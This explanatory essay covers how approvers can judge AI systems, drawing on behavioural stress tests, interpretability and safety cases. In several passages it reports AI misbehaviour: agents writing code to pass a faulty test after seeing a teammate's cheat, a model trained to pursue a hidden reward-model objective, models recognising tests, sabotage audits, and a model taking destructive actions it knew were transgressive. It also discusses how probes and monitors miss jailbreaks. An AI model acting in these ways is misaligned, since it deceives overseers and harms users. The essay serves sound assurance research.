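Their simplest example is an epidemic. At the start nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Forecasters can estimate only that difference from early case counts. In an invented example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so a forecaster can't choose between them by how well they fit the early data. But under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the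 second.

The researchers looked for the same effect in larger models. They trained each model several times on the same data, usually changing only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the model's starting values. They checked that the copies did about equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that the training hadn't used, and then gave them harder "stress tests":

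| Task | Copies | Held-out data | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 50 | 75.9% correct (standard deviation 0.1 points) | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct (standard deviation 2.4 points) |
| Judging how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with people's judgments: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender stereotypes about jobs: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with gender stereotypes about jobs: 0.26 to 0.51 |

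In the sentence test, the researchers compared matched sentences, such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". A model that doesn't associate the job with either sex should score the doctor sentence as equally similar to the other two.

The same pattern appeared in medicine. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Another 15 models predicted kidney injury from the records of about 700,000 patients. The researchers shifted the time of day in each record and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes made the models less accurate and widened the differences between their scores. Two models that differed only in their random seed mostly changed their decisions about different patients or at different times.

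Underspecification matters more in some of these tests than in others. Every copy of the photograph model did very badly on pixelated images, so their shared weakness matters more than the differences between them. The differences are more striking in the results on gender, where copies of one model differed about as much as different types of model had in earlier research.

Different models can get the same held-out score, so an approver cannot use the score alone to distinguish between them. If a company retrains its model in the same way and gets the same score, the new version may still behave differently on an unfamiliar camera. The change control plans that the FDA approves in advance should therefore specify stress tests as well as a minimum accuracy.

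A copy's score on held-out data usually predicted its stress test results poorly, so a higher score wouldn't necessarily help. Its result on one stress test was also often a poor predictor of its result on another, so a model that ignores the side markers on X-rays could still depend on the patient's position.

If many models are equally accurate, a developer may be able to choose one that depends on the right features without losing accuracy. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without the time stamps, and it predicted just as well on held-out data. London's warning that choosing simpler or more explainable models may lead to deaths doesn't apply when the chosen model is just as accurate.

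### Language models that define a concept and then misapply it

Examiners usually test people with a few well-chosen questions. A learner driver who can explain when to stop for a school bus can normally recognise one that is letting children off. Queloz and Beckmann argue that it is risky to infer a language model's behaviour from its explanations in this way, because separate mechanisms of uneven quality may produce the two.

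In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that answers key questions about a concept correctly also understands the concept. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example or statement as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that no person answers correctly unless their interpretation is correct. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation is wrong somewhere else. The term comes from the story of Potemkin's villages, which were only façades.

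The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly:

- **Classifying examples:** the reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1, which means about 27% of the answers were wrong.
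- **Writing new examples:** 40% were wrong.
- **Editing examples to fit or not fit the concept:** 40% were wrong.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly labeled that word as not rhyming.

The study is weaker because no group of people did the same tasks, and because the researchers answer the concern that the tasks were too hard only with examples of mistakes they think a person wouldn't make. Students, too, can often recite a definition without being able to use it. The researchers answer this objection better, because they also tested harder keystones that required several correct classifications as well as a definition. These predicted later answers only modestly better.

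The formal definition is also very strict. One wrong label anywhere makes a model's interpretation differ from *f\**, so even an isolated slip would count as a misunderstanding.

Two further tests ranked OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o in opposite orders, so they probably don't measure the same quality. In one, models judged whether their own examples fitted the concept. o3-mini contradicted itself about 2% of the time and GPT-4o about 32%. In the other, models wrote, answered and graded new questions based on exam questions they had got right. o3-mini had a failure rate of 0.66 on this test, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o, on the scale where guessing scores 1.

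All these models are now far behind the best ones, so the percentages are little evidence about current systems. Still, a model's explanation of when to stop for a school bus isn't good evidence that a vehicle using the model will stop. Testing the vehicle with buses gives an approver better evidence.

### Agents that cheated after seeing a teammate cheat

A more recent experiment tested whether language models follow a rule when something changes that the rule doesn't mention. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty visible test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

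When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of the agents who saw a cheat labelled "accepted" in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then used matched records that contained the same cheat and differed only in what was written about it. In one comparison, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. This fell to 68% when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw one cheated anyway.

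The label probably acted partly as permission, as Vaid suggests. But a rejected cheat also shows an agent how to pass the faulty test, which may be why rejection gave so little protection.

Even the low cheating rate among agents working alone depended on the wording of the instructions. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated.

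The effect also varied by model. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so its low rate did carry over from one setting to the other. It also reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view.

The experiments are limited because most used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The evidence is mixed on whether the habit of cheating spreads to new tasks. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. But in networks of 256 agents, where the record had no labels, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

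An approver who measured the 7% rate and then let the same agents work in teams could have underestimated cheating by a factor of 13. The software and the rule would be the same, and each agent would still be writing code. If the approved operating domain doesn't specify whether agents can see each other's work, the switch to teams wouldn't require a new approval decision.

### What a passed test leaves open

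A tester has to think of a distinction before testing it. DeGrave and colleagues tried moving a patient's shoulders to the top of an X-ray only after maps of the most influential pixels drew their attention to that area. D'Amour and colleagues say that designing good stress tests takes knowledge of the field, which a standard set of tests can't replace. A tester could have driven a Waymo past stopped school buses in a car park to check whether the software responded to the lights, but would have missed the January failure in Austin unless the test included the remote assistant.

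Developers can also train a system on the test, deliberately or by accident. Once matched pairs are public, they can end up in the training data, and a pass may then show only that the system handles those pairs. Vaid's cheating agents similarly wrote code to fit the visible tests, though on a small scale. Mancoridis and colleagues reduced this risk by using some poems written after the models' training data ended. An approver can keep some tests secret and change the irrelevant details each time, such as the street and the crossing guard's clothes.

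A harder problem is that a system may behave differently because it recognises a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the conditions of an official emissions test and reduce pollution until the test was over. A language model could learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best model they studied could distinguish test transcripts from real use with an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. That result is old, and current models are probably better at it.

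A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in one. A tester can check this with another matched pair, giving the model the same task with and without signs that it is a test, but removing every sign is difficult. It can also be dangerous for a model to mistake the real world for a test, as in the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated.

People fail matched-pair tests as well. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, changing only the applicants' names. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more replies than those with Black-sounding names. Vaid also cites research showing that people break rules more often after seeing signs that others have broken them.

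It would therefore be unreasonable to reject an AI system for failing a test that the people it replaces would fail more often. A fair comparison would give both the same pairs, which none of the studies of shortcuts or potemkin understanding described here did. It should also consider how widely failures spread, because a prejudiced employer affects only its own applicants, while a hiring model with the same prejudice could reject the same applicants at every company that uses it.

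## Evidence from inside the model

A behavioural test shows what a system did with the inputs a tester chose. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal computations to find out why it behaved that way, hoping to predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tested. If delivery vehicle B stops for crossing guards because something in its software detects the stop signal and applies the brakes, an approver has reason to expect B to stop for the next guard too.

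Getting from a finding like this to an approval takes four steps:

| Step | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find the mechanism that produces the behaviour | A description of the internal states that lead to the output | Researchers find a pattern the model doesn't use, or miss one it does |
| Show that the mechanism causes the behaviour | The output changes as predicted when researchers alter the mechanism | The mechanism can change the output but normally contributes little |
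| Show that nothing else overrides it | An account of everything else that affects the output | A competing mechanism wins in some situations |
| Show that this holds on the inputs met in use | Results on unfamiliar inputs | The mechanism works in the laboratory and breaks down elsewhere |

Most published work is about finding and altering mechanisms. This work can show that a good mechanism exists, but a vehicle can contain such a mechanism and still drive past a guard.

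### Finding the mechanism

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations, and each layer computes new activations from earlier ones. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, so researchers have to work out what they mean.

Early attempts to explain a network's answers often used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an answer. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several ways of making these maps by replacing a trained network's learned values with random ones. A map of what the network had learned should have changed completely, but some methods produced nearly the same map, apparently because they mostly traced edges in the image. Saliency maps can still suggest what to test, as when they led DeGrave and colleagues to try moving a patient's shoulders on an X-ray, but the evidence in that case came from the test.

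A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity. The most common kind, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the *h*'s are activations, and researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit labelled examples. An even simpler method is to average a model's activations over many texts about cats and treat the result as the pattern for "cat". Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* calls this "the dumbest possible technique", but linear probes take little compute and are often accurate.

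A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Similarly, Zech and colleagues' second network could identify which hospital almost any X-ray came from. This showed that the X-rays contained information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network relied on it.

Researchers also have to decide in advance what a probe should look for. Sparse autoencoders let them search without a list. Most individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very large collection:

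activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, each *a* is that pattern's strength on the current input, and training pushes most of the strengths to zero. Researchers then read the texts where a feature is strongest and label it, for example, "Golden Gate Bridge".

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

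Some of the features may also be the wrong ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activity fairly well without identifying what the activity represents. Researchers can't calculate the share of features recovered from a real model, because nobody knows its true features.

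### Showing that the mechanism causes the behaviour

Researchers can test whether a mechanism matters by altering it and seeing whether the output changes. This is like a matched-pair test inside the model, with the same input but a different internal state.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one experiment, they described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and had the model name one other symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances". This was a sensible choice because her symptoms suggest pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight. The model could have reached this answer by identifying the disease, or because medical texts often mention visual disturbances alongside the symptoms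 described.

The researchers used circuit tracing, a method they describe in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. It has four main stages:

1. They train a "replacement model", in which readable features take the place of some of the original model's components. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. For a single prompt, they draw a graph of which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer.
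3. They remove the minor connections and group features with similar meanings.
4. They alter those features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

In the graph for the pregnant patient, features for pre-eclampsia led to the model's answer. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's first suggestion became "decreased appetite", which fits the graph's other diagnosis, a bile duct problem. This is good evidence that the model used the pre-eclampsia diagnosis to reach its answer. A doctor with a puzzling patient would want this kind of evidence, but she would need it for the model's answer about her own patient.

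The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

These examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, and the graphs represent the difference as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also copies, but doesn't explain, the original model's attention, which determines which earlier words the model draws on. If an answer depends mainly on which words the model attended to, the graph leaves out the most important part of the explanation.

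An experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. At that rate, examining 1,000 different scenes with crossing guards would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. If the success rate were the same, about 750 scenes would remain unexplained. These figures are from March 2025. Automation could reduce the time considerably, but newer models are larger and more complicated.

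Altering a model can also exaggerate a mechanism's importance. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual strength, a state the model may never reach in normal use. A large effect shows that the features can change the answer, but not how much they usually contribute to it.

### When several mechanisms produce one answer

Queloz and Beckmann use the word "polyphony" for the finding that a language model's answer usually comes from several mechanisms of uneven quality working in parallel. Even the Dallas question had a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. Their examples show that these mechanisms can interact in different ways:

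- **A bad mechanism can override a good one.** Researchers found a mechanism that correctly judged whether an argument was logically valid. But the model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, because other mechanisms responded to the content.
- **One mechanism can replace another.** When researchers suppressed a component of GPT-2 that copies names, later components took over the job. In another study, twenty searches for the part of GPT-2 that performs a task found several parts that could each do it, with little overlap.
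- **Crude mechanisms can combine into a good one.** To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway that estimated the answer as roughly 92 and another that worked out that it ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

The possibility of overriding is the most serious for an approver. Suppose a vehicle's network adds up contributions for and against stopping, and the vehicle stops if the total is above zero. In this invented example, one contribution comes from a detector that recognises a guard's stop signal:

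| Situation | Detector | Everything else | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | +3 | −1 | +2 | Stops |
| Test track, detector suppressed | 0 | −1 | −1 | Drives on |
| School run, with a bus waiting behind | +3 | −4 | −1 | Drives on |

Researchers at the test track could find the detector and show that it makes the vehicle stop. The detector works just as well on the school run, but the vehicle drives past the guard. Waymo described a similar fault with school buses in August 2025, in which its cars detected the bus's signals and began to respond, but a rule about clearing the way then overrode that response.

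An approver therefore can't infer sound behaviour from one sound mechanism without also knowing a limit on the other contributions to the output. If the other contributions in this example always stayed above −3, the vehicle would stop whenever the detector worked. But they include whatever the researchers couldn't interpret, such as the error nodes in a circuit graph, so the researchers can't establish that limit by studying only the parts they understand.

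Backup mechanisms make negative results hard to interpret too. If suppressing a mechanism doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still have been using it, with another mechanism taking over when it was suppressed. For the same reason, a developer who removes a mechanism that produces dangerous behaviour can't assume the behaviour is gone.

An approver could also be too strict. In the addition example, the model makes a rough estimate that would be a poor way to add on its own, but the complete method gives the right answer. Queloz and Beckmann warn against concluding that a model doesn't understand a task just because part of its method is crude.

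Much of their evidence comes from small or old models. They argue that larger models are, if anything, better at forming general methods, though the models may not always use them. They also think researchers can study one task without reconstructing a whole model. This would help an approver who cares mainly about crossing guards, but the researchers would still have to find everything that could outweigh the detector.

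### Whether the mechanism holds up in use

A good mechanism can stop working properly in new conditions, even if nothing overrides it in the laboratory. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the turns of taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly all its turns were legal, but a few implied streets that couldn't exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to make frequent detours. They concluded that it hadn't learned the street map.

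Queloz and Beckmann describe later work with Freitas that found an accurate map in the model's activations. The model went wrong when locating the taxi on the map. On detours, and on journeys twice as long as those in training, the signal for the taxi's position became too weak, and the model could settle on the wrong junction. Someone who had found the map and tested it only on ordinary journeys would have expected the model to handle detours well.

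Probes have the same problem when developers use them to monitor a deployed model. They take so little compute that a company could run one on every input to flag dangerous requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by training probes to detect harmful requests to the company's Gemma 2 model.

The researchers made the task difficult. Some harmful requests included "jailbreaks", texts meant to trick a model into complying, and some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

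The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar data, with an area under the curve of about 0.999. Probes based on sparse autoencoders did worse. A probe using a single feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, and it did well on similar examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a few readable features would be less likely to pick up shortcuts. They also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered the score by less than 0.003 on familiar test data, but by 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The autoencoders had apparently lost information that mattered more in new conditions. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

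The autoencoders were useful for finding shortcuts, though. The researchers used them to discover that the harmful training examples were all instructions, while some harmless ones were questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers corrected this before the final tests, which probably helped the linear probe do so well.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports much worse results for probes. One probe correctly classified 99.4% of familiar examples, but 0% of one unfamiliar collection of harmful requests and 1.2% of another. Across three models, the best result on either collection was 42%.

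DeepMind's training data may explain some of the difference, because it included jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, which made many shortcuts useless. The measures may also explain some of it. The area under the curve shows only whether harmful requests score higher than harmless ones, so a probe can do well on it and still miss every harmful request because its threshold is too high. An approver should ask how many harmful requests the probe catches, and how many false alarms it raises, at the threshold the company will use.

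Small changes in the training data can matter too. In an experiment described in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), researchers trained a linear probe ten times to detect whether a question is answerable, each time on a different sample of the same data. Its scores on unfamiliar data varied widely. D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary models.

Reading a probe's features and removing the bad ones may not fix its drop in performance on unfamiliar data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), researchers removed features whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task, but the probes recovered only a small part of the lost performance. A probe therefore needs its own track record before an approver can rely on it.

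### Searching for a hidden objective

The most direct way to test these tools is to build a model with a known problem and ask people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in an "auditing game" in 2025. They gave a model invented documents about biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

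The model also began to exploit biases it had encountered only in the documents. For example, the documents described a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and the model began to add such verses although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, as well as the specific habits it was trained on.

Four teams who didn't know about this objective investigated the model, and three of them found it. Those three had access to the model's internals and its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

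The result shows that access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the biases. Amodei says only that "some of them productively applied interpretability tools". All the teams examined the same model, which had a hidden objective, so the game can't show how often they would have wrongly flagged a normal model.

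Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with circuit tracing, already knowing what they were looking for. A feature for the reward-model biases was active in all 100 conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but for only 1 of the same 100 questions and statements without the conversation formatting. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of one extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

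Another example shows how easily an intervention can mislead. The model had learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, and it answered "Chocolate" when the researchers asked for the best ingredient for a soup. Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", although the graph showed only a weak route through those features. Stronger routes linked recipes directly to chocolate, probably because training had rewarded that answer so often. An auditor who relied only on the intervention might have concluded that the hidden objective was the main cause, and would have missed most of the explanation.

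Anthropic has since tested its audits on more hostile models. "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", a January 2026 study listed on its *Alignment Science Blog*, covers models trained to sabotage the company overtly. The reported success is encouraging, but a model that conceals its aims would be harder to catch.

### Amodei's brain scan and Nanda's reply

Amodei wants developers to be able to give each advanced model a "brain scan" before release that would very likely reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. He argues that behavioural tests are unreliable for detecting deception, and compares them to asking people whether they are terrorists.

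Anthropic aims to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but he worried that powerful AI would arrive first. He didn't want governments to mandate scans yet because it wasn't clear what a law should require, but he wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability before release.

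The value of a clean scan depends on how many dangerous models it would catch. If *q* is the chance that a model is dangerous before the scan, *d* is the share of dangerous models that the scan detects, and there are no false alarms, then

P(dangerous | clean scan) = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + 1 − q]

For a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, the formula gives:

| Dangerous models that the scan detects | Chance of danger after a clean scan |
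|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Lindsey and colleagues' assessment of their own methods was close to the top row. They wrote that finding no problem would be only modest evidence of safety, because there was a significant chance that they had missed one. Evidence that a problem exists can be much stronger, since researchers can alter the suspicious mechanism and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers can use auditing games to estimate *d*, but one artificial model and four teams are far too few for a reliable estimate, and a real problem might look very different from a planted one.

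Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked with Smith on the probe tests, replied in 2025 that interpretability is unlikely to make safeguards for very advanced AI highly reliable. He argued that the tools miss things, and that researchers have no known correct answers to check against, so they can't tell how much is missed. Models may also contain a long tail of messy rules that a simple description would leave out. He added that proving a model contains no mechanism for deception is very hard, and that a capable model might learn to make its computations harder to read.

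Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests can provide high reliability either. He recommends using interpretability as one layer among several, because it may catch problems that other methods miss. If two checks each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. But if both checks miss the same models, the second adds nothing. Interpretability could therefore be valuable even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, as long as it misses different models.

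Nanda's position fits the current evidence better than Amodei's goal for 2027. But the two positions are closer than they may seem, because Amodei never said that interpretability was the only reliable approach, and Nanda corrected his reply to acknowledge this. Nanda is also less confident about what could happen if AI systems take over much of the research.

In 2024, Anthropic's Roger Grosse sketched how interpretability might support a safety case for a model capable of sabotage. Researchers would look for "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. If these features were active more than a handful of times after release, the company would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. Grosse said none of his sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

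This plan handles new conditions better than a single scan would, because the company would keep watching the features on the inputs the model receives in use. Finding the right features is harder. The researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill points out that automated labelling needs examples in which a feature is active, but these features should almost never be active in ordinary use. Researchers could train other models to misbehave and look for the features there, but they would then need to show that the same features mark harmful intentions in the model they plan to release.

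The threshold would also be hard to meet. Suppose a feature activates by mistake in one conversation in a million, and the model has 10 million conversations a day (both figures are invented). The company would get about 10 false alarms on the first day. To have no more than five in a year, it would need an error rate of about one in 730 million.

The plan also assumes that a model can't commit sabotage without activating one of the listed features. If several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, researchers would need to find all of them. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that Anthropic later spent six months assessing the sabotage risk from a real model, Claude Opus 4, and found that separate arguments for capability, alignment and control were inadequate.

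### Internal evidence in Anthropic's 2026 releases

Anthropic now includes evidence from inside the model in some of its system cards, the documents in which a company reports its tests of a new model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

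A behavioural test would have trouble showing this. Developers can try to teach a model to recognise that an action is forbidden, but if it already recognises this and acts anyway, more examples of forbidden actions may not help, because the distinction isn't controlling its behaviour. The finding therefore helped diagnose the problem, but it didn't stop the release.

Other kinds of evidence had clearer effects on Anthropic's decisions. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. In a September system card, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from its models "low" instead of "very low", a change it had already discussed in an August risk report. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty following outcome evidence, namely the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity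 tests.

Internal evidence played a larger part in the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioural audit. A judge then scored the evidence that the model had recognised the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant the internal evidence linked this recognition to a specific choice the model made.

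In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a critic of the system card, reports that 43% of transcripts had such a score, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. The audit results were too favourable if recognising a test made the model more careful, or too harsh if the model took risks because it treated the situation as unreal.

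Anthropic could estimate the effect by suppressing the features that represent being tested, repeating the audits and counting the harmful actions. It would also have to repeat the audits with unrelated features suppressed by a similar amount, because any disturbance to a model can change its behaviour.

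## How safety cases and approval rules combine the evidence

An approver who has a model's track record, its test results and some findings about its internals still has to work out what they justify together. The usual tool for this is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in aerospace, health care and car-making now write them too.

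### A safety case for vehicle A

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define three parts of a safety case, and engineers usually add a fourth:

- **Claim:** a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "this vehicle brakes for pedestrians".
- **Evidence:** the test results, records or analyses that bear on a claim.
- **Argument:** the reasoning that explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, justifies a larger claim.
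- **Defeater:** a doubt that would break the argument if it turned out to be correct.

A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that links evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is enough.

A short case for delivery vehicle A might have this top claim: over the next year, A will injure fewer people per mile than human drivers would on its routes. Four smaller claims support it. The figures are invented and follow the earlier example, in which A injures 1 person per million miles in ordinary driving and 1,001 per million in scenes with a crossing guard:

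| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | After A moves to the school run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A has injured 2 people per million miles, and human drivers injure 5 | 20 injuries in 10 million miles (outcome evidence) | A was lucky | Still true |
| 2. A brakes for people in its path, whatever they are wearing | 300 varied track trials without a failure (evidence of understanding) | The trials were easier than real streets | Still true |
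| 3. A's software will not change | The developer's release records | A supplier updates a component | Still true |
| 4. Crossing guards will appear in at most 0.4% of A's miles | A survey of the routes, which found 0.1% | The operator changes the routes | False, because the figure is now 1% |

The argument is that an overall injury rate depends on the rate in each situation and how often each situation arises. If neither changes much, last year's overall rate is a good forecast. Luck is not a serious threat to claim 1, because 20 injuries in 10 million miles put the upper limit on the rate at about 2.9 per million miles, well below 5.

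Claim 4 exists because a tester found that A drives past a crossing guard's stop sign. The case's writer can't deny this, so they must show that guards are present on less than 0.4% of miles, the point at which the fault would push A above the human rate. On the school run, A's rate climbs to 11 per million, so the top claim fails even though the other three supporting claims are still true. Without the tester's finding, the writer would have assumed that the mix of situations would stay the same, and nobody would have known which part of the mix to watch.

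The choice of top claim matters as much as the evidence. If the top claim were that A obeys anyone entitled to direct traffic, the same test would refute it on the first day, no matter how few people A had injured.

### People's understanding of a system and the system's grasp of its task

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers have to test a critical system and also understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with each one. They first identify the hazards and turn them into requirements. They then check that the detailed specifications meet those requirements, that the finished system matches the specifications, and that anything extra in it does no harm. Engineers can't do these checks on a learned component, because nobody writes a specification for the internal values it learns in training.

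Bloomfield and Rushby require people to understand the system, whereas evidence of understanding shows whether the system's outputs depend on the right features. Either can be present without the other. Engineers fully understand a simple collision radar, but it can't tell a crossing guard from a lamp post. A neural network might recognise guards reliably without anybody knowing how. Doctors could read every term in Caruana's pneumonia model, which still treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

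An approver mainly needs to know whether the system makes the right distinctions. Understanding its design is one way to find out, and often the best way for rare situations, because it can cover cases that nobody has tested.

### Checkable parts around a learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect anyone to understand learned components well enough to be confident in them, so they want confidence to come from simpler parts, called guards, that check those components while they run. Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect that the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, so the safety claim doesn't depend on the AI that flies the aircraft.

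A similar checker could keep claim 4 true for vehicle A. Using a clock and a map, the checker could keep A off streets with school crossings at the start and end of the school day, without A learning anything about guards. Engineers could verify the checker thoroughly, but it would still fail if a school changed its hours and nobody updated the timetable, or if a guard escorted a class to the library at eleven in the morning.

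This approach doesn't work for most road hazards, because a checker has to know what is around the vehicle, and that normally takes machine learning. Some cars have a simple emergency braking system as a backup. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one hazard (one American study sorted crashes into 37 categories) and that, in one set of tests, current emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. Emergency braking wouldn't help with A's fault either, because A ignores a signal from someone who is not yet in its path.

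A second learned system, built separately, could act as the checker. If each system misses 1 in 10,000 hazards and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1 in 100 million. But Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to show that the mistakes are unrelated, since some scenes are hard for any system. If 1% of the first system's misses come from scenes where the second also fails, both miss about 1 in a million, 100 times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated.

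In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) sum up their position as preferring "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They want regulators to judge the whole deployed system and, for high-risk uses, to encourage or require outside monitoring, separation between components, and designs that fail safely.

The opposing view, called the trustworthiness perspective, is that developers can assure the learned component itself. Several research groups have proposed ways to do this for vehicles. Developers would list the hazards, write requirements for what the system must perceive, and collect enough good training data to cover them. They could then test the result, restrict its use and analyse it for weaknesses.

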